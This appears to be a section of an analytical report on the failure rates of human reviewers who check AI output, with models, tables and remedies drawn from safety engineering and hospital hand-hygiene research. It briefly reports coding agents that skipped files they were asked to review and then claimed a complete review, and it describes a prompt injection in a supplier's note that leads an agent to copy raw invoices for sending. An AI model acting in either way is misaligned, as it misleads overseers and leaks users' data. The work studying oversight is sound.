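| Dependence | Second reviewer fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.37 | 0.14 |
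| Moderate | (1 + 6 × 0.37)/7 = 0.46 | 0.17 |
| High | (1 + 0.37)/2 = 0.685 | 0.25 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.37 |

The two reviewers' failures can be dependent even if neither reviewer influences the other. Suppose that everyone skips half the checks on busy days and a tenth on quiet days, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. Each reviewer still skips 30 per cent on average, but fails with probability 0.55 on a busy day and 0.19 on a quiet one. If their failures are independent on any given day, both fail on 0.55² = 30 per cent of faulty outputs on busy days and 0.19² = 4 per cent on quiet ones. The average is 17 per cent, the same as under moderate dependence.

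A shared habit can do more damage than a shared workload. If the whole team has learned that a certain type of letter doesn't need checking, both reviewers skip the same 30 per cent. Their misses are independent only on the letters they do check, where each has a 0.1 chance of missing an error, so both fail with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.31. The second reviewer costs as much as the first but lowers *F* by only six percentage points.

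After an overfilled petrol tank exploded at Buncefield in 2005, the British fuel industry received new guidance on checking. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes levels of dependence between a checker and the person being checked. Dependence is high if the checker could work out the right answer alone but has a common link with the first person, or is likely to make the same mistake. It is low only if the checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to expose errors. An analyst who cannot justify a level should claim no benefit from the check.

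Two doctors on the same ward who read the same AI draft are clearly linked, so high dependence and a joint failure rate of 0.25 are a sensible default, in line with Swain and Guttmann's advice. Yang and Park found a possible way to reduce dependence. In their preliminary regression, it was about 26 percentage points lower when two consecutive actions used different areas of the display. But the same student performed both actions, and the regression explained only about a third of the variation.

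An AI system could also act as the second reviewer, but its failure rate would need to be measured just as a person's does. It would not pick up the ward's habits, but it might skip checks of its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

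### What gets through in a day

If an organisation's AI produces 1,000 outputs a day and 1 per cent are faulty, there are 10 faulty outputs a day. In the middle case for comparisons, one reviewer lets through 3.7 of them, or about 925 over 250 working days. Two highly dependent reviewers let through 2.5 a day. For work that takes judgement, a single reviewer lets through 6.5 a day, and in the high case 8.5.

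Safety engineers often express a safeguard's value as the factor by which it reduces risk. A reviewer with an *F* of 0.1 reduces risk tenfold. The middle case gives a factor of 2.7, the judgement case 1.5 and the high case 1.2. If the organisation can tolerate only one bad output a day and uses a middle-case reviewer, it would also have to reduce the AI's fault rate from 1 per cent to about 0.27 per cent.

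These figures assume that the reviewers keep up with the volume. In the middle case they do 700 real checks a day and catch 6.3 faults. If the volume doubles to 2,000 outputs a day and they still manage only 700 checks, the skip rate rises to 0.65 and *F* to 0.69, so 13.7 faults get through each day instead of 3.7. The reviewers still catch 6.3, and *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an organisation's feedback responds only to the errors it detects.

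### When reviewers choose what to check

An approval log may reveal how many outputs reviewers skip, but *s* concerns only the faulty ones. Let *q* be the share of all outputs that reviewers skip, *p* the share of all outputs that are faulty, and *u* the share of skipped outputs that are faulty. Then

*s* = *qu*/*p*.

If skipped outputs are faulty as often as the rest, *u* equals *p* and the two skip rates are the same. Over ten days, the organisation has 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and its reviewers skip 3,000.

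| Faulty outputs among the 3,000 skipped | *s* | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (reviewers skip safer outputs) | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 30 (no selection) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 60 (faults look routine) | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The same log is therefore consistent with failure rates from 0.24 to 0.64, and probably with rates outside that range.

Some evidence points to a lower *s*. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, for example, most developers said they checked risky requests more carefully. But this helps only if reviewers can recognize danger at a glance. As AI systems improve, the obvious faults will probably disappear first, leaving a larger share of the remaining faults in outputs that look safe to skip.

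Sometimes software selects which outputs people review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. In a test of AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (*READY or Not*, 2026) evaluated a rule that sends a case to a person only when the agent's stated confidence is low. Under such a rule, a mistake made with high stated confidence goes out without a human check and counts towards *s*, even though no reviewer skipped it.

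How much this matters depends on how well the agent's confidence tracks its mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to qualify at the same target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave just five different confidence values across all its cases, which makes it hard to rank them by confidence.

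An organisation can estimate *u* by auditing a random sample of the skipped outputs, but the sample has to be large. An audit of 300 would find about 1.5 faults on average if reviewers skip the safer outputs, 3 if there is no selection and 6 if faults look routine. Counts this small vary so much by chance that the organisation could easily mistake one case for another.

### What others assume

Published assumptions about reviewers of AI output are mostly more optimistic than the middle case, and few come from measurements. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that people who evaluate approval systems for AI agents usually treat the reviewer as perfect and always available, which amounts to an *F* of zero. Turan's simulation uses a reviewer who catches everything up to a set number of requests. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum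 of 20 per cent. That minimum is still higher than the 17 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers early in their sessions.

Chatrath and colleagues assume that 90 per cent of the cases a person reviews end up correct. They say they did not measure this, and they test other values from 80 to 100 per cent. Their assumption is less demanding than an *F* of 0.1, because some reviewed cases were correct to begin with. Suppose the agent is right in 60 of every 100 cases it sends for review, and the reviewer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. To reach 90, the reviewer must fix 30 of the 40 mistakes, so *F* is 0.25. With an *F* of 0.37, 85 cases would end up correct, which is within the range they tested, but with an *F* of 0.65, which seems more likely for clinical judgement, only 74 would.

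Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Those that involve human review tend to give no failure rate for it. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind started from the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no case studies or empirical evidence for the premise. As a counter-example, it cited an incident in which nobody had tried to hide anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes.

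*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) carried this premise over into a later safety case, then withdrew it because it contained no number and no measurement was relevant to it. The paper replaced it with a testable claim that the checks must detect at least a stated number of the attempts a given kind of adversary would make, without too many false alarms.

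A low inconsistency rate does not show that evaluations are accurate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an AI and a person evaluate bids for contracts. The observed inconsistency rate was 2.8 per cent, below a limit of 5 per cent based on how much human evaluators vary. But if the person copied the AI's scores, the two would agree perfectly and all of the AI's mistakes would go through.

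Regulators of hazardous industries have been doing this for longer and are stricter. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at 0.1 in a well-designed system. It allows a figure as low as 0.01 only where the site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring them. The fuel storage guidance sets a minimum of 0.1 for an ordinary alarm that depends on an operator, and suggests a higher figure if time is short. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* leaves the choice of number to specialists.

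Companies have still tried to claim greater human reliability. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes risk studies that fuel companies submitted after the Buncefield explosion. Some used an error probability of 0.001, which HSE's experts considered very low and wanted strong evidence for. One engineer did not know where his company's figures came from, only that it had always used them. Others took a starting value from the HEART method but left out the conditions that raise it, such as a shortage of time.

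HSE can also refuse to give an operator any credit. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives as examples operators who have other demands on their time, or who rely on the same sensor as the control system they are backing up. A doctor who has thirty letters waiting and sees only the AI's own summary of the chart would fit both descriptions, so a plan that followed HSE's approach would assume that she stops none of the AI's errors.

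Reviewers of AI output usually have no alarm, so HSE's 0.1 is better treated as the lowest failure rate a plan can claim without its own measurements. A reviewer with an *F* of 0.1 has less than a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 seeded faults in a row, so even this modest run is decent evidence that the true failure rate is lower. Supporting 0.01 takes 299 in a row, and supporting 0.001 takes nearly 3,000. The seeded faults must also be about as hard to find as real ones. Ghanem would also want evidence that reviewers can do the task unaided and have enough time for each decision.

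### Values for planning

The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence in each row. Because they are wide, a planner should check whether the plan is still acceptable at the top of the range. A planner who is unsure which case applies should average the cases, weighted by how likely each is, rather than take the middle one. For example, giving the low and high cases a 25 per cent chance each, and the middle case for comparisons 50 per cent, gives an average *F* of 0.42.

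| Setting | *s* | *m* | Range for *F* | Planning value | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing output with a source, with regular seeded faults | 0.05–0.1 | 0.05–0.12 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.20 | Good for airport screening, untested for AI review |
| Comparing output with a source, ordinary conditions | 0.1–0.5 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.15–0.60 | 0.37 | Weak: mostly expert estimates |
| Judging code, diagnoses or arguments | 0.05–0.4 | 0.33–0.6 | 0.36–0.76 | 0.65 | Fair for *m*, weak for *s* |
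| Permission prompts in everyday language, short session | Unknown | Unknown | 0.40–0.46 | 0.45 | One small experiment |
| Permission prompts showing raw commands | Unknown | Unknown | 0.83–0.95 | 0.86 | One large test, by the company that sells the tool |
| Approval in batches, a second or two per item | 0.99 or more | Irrelevant | 0.99–1 | 1 | One well-documented insurer |
| Two reviewers from one team, each with an *F* of 0.37 | 0.3 each | 0.1 each | 0.17–0.37 | 0.25 | Weak: expert estimates and small experiments |

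## Which remedies reduce violations, and which reduce errors?

An employer whose reviewers let through too many faults can try to get them to check outputs more often or help them notice more faults when they do, but few remedies do both. Suppose two reviewers each let through 60 per cent of faulty outputs, one because she doesn't know the subject and the other mostly because he doesn't read what he approves.

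| Reviewer | *F* now | After a course that halves the miss rate | After a threat that halves the skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, misses 60% of faults | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Skips 55% of faulty outputs, misses 11% of the rest | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Training does little for reviewers who don't look at the outputs. Threatening punishment doesn't help reviewers who look but can't see the fault, and it may make their work worse, because they can protect themselves by rejecting correct outputs they are unsure about.

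### Training

Training should lower the miss rate by giving reviewers knowledge they lack. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures. It cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. But training does not remove the bias, as the trial of doctors trained in AI in Pakistan showed. Practice on one kind of fault also may not help reviewers find another, since the students in Becker's experiments got no better at finding a target that never appeared in the extra trials.

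Training has a poor record of stopping people from skipping checks. Hospitals have tried for decades to make staff clean their hands, and *How a smiley protects health* reports that compliance often returns to its old level after a one-off course. Most staff already know they should wash their hands, so they learn little from a course. Signs and posters alone seem to have no sizeable effect. One programme of repeated personal feedback kept compliance above that of a comparison group for three years, but it took so much work that hospitals struggled to run it.

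Training can still reduce skipping when people don't know the rule, as may have been true of some staff in the Lausanne morphine exercise.

### Clearer evidence

Even a skilled and careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

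They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Every participant judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
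| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate was a benefit of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The arrangement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, of which each group approved 7 of 30.

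The clearest screen took twice as long as the short description and felt much more demanding. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, and people with hundreds to make might skip more of the prompts. Suppose they skip 30 per cent of the short ones. If the experiment's results hold for the prompts they do read, they would still let fewer unsafe requests through with the clearest screen unless they skipped more than 58 per cent of its prompts.

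The summary also has to be right. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that detects harmful consequences, it caught 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on the summary will probably approve most of the violations the software missed.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. By that standard, a link from each dose in a letter to the matching line in the chart should help a doctor more than a paragraph about why the AI chose the dose. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. This would help developers decide which prompts to read closely.

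### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can't anchor on it. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, those who answered first were less likely to follow bad advice. Answering first could also make people defend their own answer against good advice. The experiment did not measure participants' thinking, so it can't show why answering first helped.

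This remedy should also reduce skipping, because a reviewer has to look at the case to give a sensible answer. But it takes a lot of time. A doctor who writes down every dose from the chart before opening the AI's letter has done much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

The AI should not see the reviewer's answer either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in diagnosis, one group of clinicians gave their assessment before the AI gave a second opinion. The AI's instructions were to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the clinician's answer had influenced it. If so, agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it looked. The finding of influence comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers added after seeing the transcripts.

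Software can also make people answer questions before they approve an AI's output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking what would happen if a key step changed worked less well, and combining the two kinds of question may not have helped or may even have been harmful. Participants still thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so staff who are allowed to choose may pick the less effective kind.

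However, *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

### Shorter sessions

Tired reviewers see less, so shorter sessions should lower the miss rate, and they may also lower the skip rate. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* describes a study of more than 4,000 caregivers with 13.7 million opportunities to wash their hands. They washed 43 per cent of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35 per cent at the end. Caregivers may sometimes have forgotten and sometimes decided not to bother. The end of a shift may also be busier than the start.

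If fatigue caused the whole decline, shorter shifts could recover at most eight percentage points, but the caregivers failed to wash their hands 57 per cent of the time even when fresh. Anthropic's testers similarly approved most of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. Shorter sessions are worth trying, but they won't fix a check that people mostly skip from the start. They can also backfire if the reviewer has to review the same number of items in less time.

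### Electronic monitoring

The best long-term evidence on getting people to follow a rule comes from a study of badges that record when hospital staff use a hand sanitiser dispenser. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues) followed 71 hospital units for up to three and a half years. According to UCLA Anderson Review, dispenser use rose 62 per cent when monitoring began, from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day. Workers without badges didn't change their behaviour, so the badges probably caused the rise.

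Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. By the third year it had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above its level before monitoring. The effect varied widely between units, and those with better compliance beforehand gained more.

Some units later stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Use in those units fell to 28.4 times a day, compared with 35 before the programme. The article gives 28.4 for two different averages, so one may be an error, but Staats and colleagues confirm that compliance ended below its starting level. They suggest that monitoring had replaced the staff's own motivation, which did not return when the monitoring ended. Alternatively, these units may already have been in decline for other reasons.

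Feedback may work better when it is immediate. *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* describes a trial by Storey and colleagues on three wards, where a badge turned from green to amber to red if the wearer did not clean their hands. Compliance tripled to 66.5 per cent and stayed up in the next phase, when the badges gave no feedback. When staff instead received tables and graphs of their past performance, compliance fell. A coloured badge both reminds people who forgot and embarrasses people who didn't bother, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the non-compliance was deliberate.

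An AI review tool could similarly warn a doctor who is about to sign a letter without opening the chart. But if managers reward doctors for the number of charts they open, doctors will probably open more charts without necessarily reading them.

### Audits

People follow rules better while an auditor watches. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, a study of hand hygiene audits, reports that auditors struggled to stay unnoticed, which was partly why staff doubted the results. An audit that staff don't believe is unlikely to change what they do. The study cites evidence that auditors get more accurate figures if they stay on a ward for no more than 10 to 20 minutes.

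For AI review, auditors can re-examine approved outputs without watching reviewers work. These audits are more informative when faults have been planted in the outputs, because the auditor already knows the right answer. EDPS also wants auditors to examine how heavily reviewers depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendation 95 per cent of the time. That rate is a reason to investigate, but an approval rate doesn't show how carefully the officers checked.

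Auditing a sample takes less work than checking everything, but it happens after the decision, so a person may already have lost a benefit or taken a wrong dose. Nobody corrects the cases outside the sample unless the audit leads someone to look for them.

### Penalties and reporting without blame

A penalty can deter only what a person decides to do. Most employers would impose it after a fault gets through, when they often can't tell whether the reviewer checked the output. In the middle case for work that takes judgement, with *s* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.5, 65 of 100 faults get through. The reviewer had checked 35 of those 65 outputs, so more than half of the penalties would be for honest misses. In the middle case for comparing an output with a source, the share would be 7 in 37, or about a fifth.

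To deter skipping, penalties also have to be large or likely. Suppose the hospital audits one letter in 100 to see whether the doctor opened the chart. Each skipped check saves her four minutes, so the penalty would have to be worse for her than losing 400 minutes. If the hospital penalises her only when the audited letter contains a wrong dose, her chance of a penalty falls to one in 5,000, and the penalty would have to be worse than losing 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours.

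People don't weigh shortcuts this coldly, and evidence from practice gives little support for punishment as the main remedy. In Reason's offshore survey, fear of getting caught explained relatively little of the rule-breaking. The number of court cases over invented citations kept rising for years after judges began fining lawyers. Penalties may still have an effect, since nobody knows how many checks people would have skipped without them.

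Fear can also keep a reviewer from stopping a fault she has found. EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into categories. Advisers could formally override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser who noticed a mistake and left it in place would add to the miss rate, and a harsher penalty for disagreeing with the system would make that more common.

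Confidential reporting doesn't reduce violations or errors by itself, but it can show which remedy to use. Airlines learned about routine violations in their cockpits only after promising crews confidentiality and no punishment. The EDPS likewise asks organisations not to make the reviewer a scapegoat. If a controller misses an alert, the EDPS wants the organisation to investigate why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures gave enough guidance.

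Reporting can backfire if managers hear that the workload is impossible and do nothing, because staff will conclude that the shortcut is acceptable. A blanket amnesty would also protect someone who knowingly falsifies records. An employer could promise not to punish missed faults or reported shortcuts, but still penalise people who record a check they never did. That penalty would target a deliberate act, whether or not the letter contained a fault.

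### Review time and working conditions

Protected time should reduce situational violations, since people skip checks when they have no time for them. EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers enough time for each task. Judging whether a picture shows a traffic offence, for example, takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving. EDPS also asks for stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, and for assurance that reviewers won't suffer for overriding the system. It points to social media moderators, who may have only seconds to assess distressing material and often get no mental health support.

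Giving reviewers more time won't help on its own if managers reward speed. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review because their targets favoured volume over accuracy. With an extra hour each, reviewers would probably have processed more notices.

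The EDPS gives no minimum review time and says it is not interpreting the law. It supports its advice on time and working conditions mainly with case examples, not trials, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The causal argument is still strong in the most obvious situations, because a reviewer who has 54 seconds for a four-minute check can't complete it, however good their contract or training.

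### Steps people can't bypass

Software that won't release a letter until the doctor has opened the chart stops her from forgetting or deliberately skipping that step. But she can still open the chart without reading it, much as nurses scanned barcodes away from the patient.

A system that blocks unsafe results is harder to evade than one that requires a click. Hossain and colleagues also tested using their software to stop any action that broke the user's limits or had an unclear history, so nobody had to notice the problem. For one agent, this cut the share of unsafe actions that took effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent and disrupted legitimate work only slightly.

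A software block is dangerous when it is wrong and nobody can lift it. EDPS describes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information and struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. A hospital's software therefore needs an emergency override that records who used it and why. Someone must review those records before staff start using the override routinely.

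### Permission rules that users write

One way to reduce prompts is to let people decide in advance what an AI agent may do. Yan tested this in the August 2026 experiment where people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Thirty-five participants wrote plain-language rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

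| | Approved every action | A model screened first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but gave worse protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions that people blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among those who wrote rules than among those who approved everything one at a time. It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saving was too small to distinguish from chance.

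Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically. Only 10 of the 35 participants banned the assistant from reading private information, although a ban would not have blocked any action the task needed.

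It is unclear why these participants approved so much. People who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so the remaining prompts went to people more willing to say yes. That may explain part of the 66.8 per cent, but not why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. They reported feeling in control, as did both other groups.

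Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, which weakens the comparison, although the result was similar among those recruited at first. The experiment also simulated a single day with nothing at stake. It is evidence against these four broad rules with "ask" as a middle option, not against every rule set in advance.

Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that software could detect when someone repeatedly approves messages to one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient only. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. If someone had been approving messages without reading them, a permanent rule based on those approvals would let later messages go unchecked too.

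### Fewer human checks

Moving routine approvals to an automatic check could lower the rates of both violations and errors. Reviewers would have fewer reasons to skip reviews and more time for each one, and a larger share of the items they saw would be faulty. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. An automatic check clears 900, including one dangerous request by mistake, and sends the other 100 to a reviewer. The reviewer now sees nine dangerous requests per 100 instead of one.

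If she let through 86 per cent before, as Anthropic's testers did, 8.6 of the ten dangerous requests would have gone ahead. With the automatic check, one goes ahead without her seeing it, along with any of the other nine she approves. The check makes things safer if she approves less than 84 per cent of those nine. At 60 per cent, the total falls to 6.4. If seeing fewer prompts doesn't make her more careful, as it didn't in Yan's short experiment, the total rises slightly to 8.7.

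*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes other ways to ask users for approval less often. Some products let users approve a whole plan instead of each step, and others run commands freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox protects the user only if it is set up correctly. An "always allow" option also reduces prompts, but it widens what the agent may do in ways the user may not notice.

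Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding what to automate: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can undo them, how quickly someone must act, how easily a machine can verify the result, and whether an attacker could interfere. When a system searches code for known kinds of flaw, a machine can easily verify the results. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those. Ghanem would leave people to decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for it and halt it as a last resort.

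The main objection is that people lose a skill they seldom use. The EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot had disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly manually in a situation they had too little training for. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made the general point in 1983 that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks that are too hard to automate. Gan and Gan make a similar argument about checking, using a model of an organisation that stops paying for practice.

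This objection supports regular practice more than it supports keeping every prompt. A developer who approves 200 routine commands without reading them isn't practising recognising a dangerous one. Working through seeded faults without the AI's help would exercise that skill directly, though it would take some of the time that automation saved.

Fewer human checks may also weaken accountability, since nobody has approved the decision that did harm. But a reviewer who signs 400 decisions without reading them takes the blame for decisions they didn't control. An organisation can instead name a person who sets the limits of the automatic check, tests it and answers for its failures. That person would need the authority to switch the check off, because one wrong setting can affect thousands of decisions before anyone reviews a sample.

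### Planning for unreliable overseers

Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that the overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. He takes the idea from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and limited terms of office protect citizens from officials who turn out to be unfit. Well-founded trust can then grow because people don't have to rely on anyone's good character. He distinguishes overseers who take part in a decision from those who audit or correct it afterwards, and offers six principles:

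- An organisation must justify its use of AI and produce evidence that its human oversight works.
- Auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- Several people share important decisions.
- No oversight body has unlimited powers.
- People can challenge decisions, and overseers answer for their failures.
- The organisation discloses how its oversight works and how well it performs.

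Laux expects every principle to improve incentives wherever it applies, but is less sure that the principles improve competence. Rotation could even reduce competence, since new auditors have to learn the system. His two problems, bad incentives and lack of competence, correspond roughly to violations and errors. But he counts lack of time, tiredness and boredom among bad incentives, and these can also cause errors.

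A second reviewer can reduce violations by making it harder for one dishonest or lazy person to approve something alone. To reduce errors by pooling judgements, a group almost always needs at least three members, Laux thinks, so he would add a third person to the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches. Swain and Guttmann had doubts about a third checker, but they were discussing people who check one after another. EDPS describes an arrangement that avoids some of this problem by having two people judge the same case at the same time without seeing each other's answers.

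These expectations come from reasoning about institutions, not from trials, and Laux wrote mainly about public bodies. His demand for evidence is the easiest to apply elsewhere, because a company can measure its reviewers before relying on them. Distrust could also make reviewers less willing to follow rules for their own sake, as the badges may have done with hospital staff.

A bad organisational culture could make the whole scheme fail. EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Rotating such reviewers, or adding a third, would change little if they all answered to the same manager and worked to the same targets.
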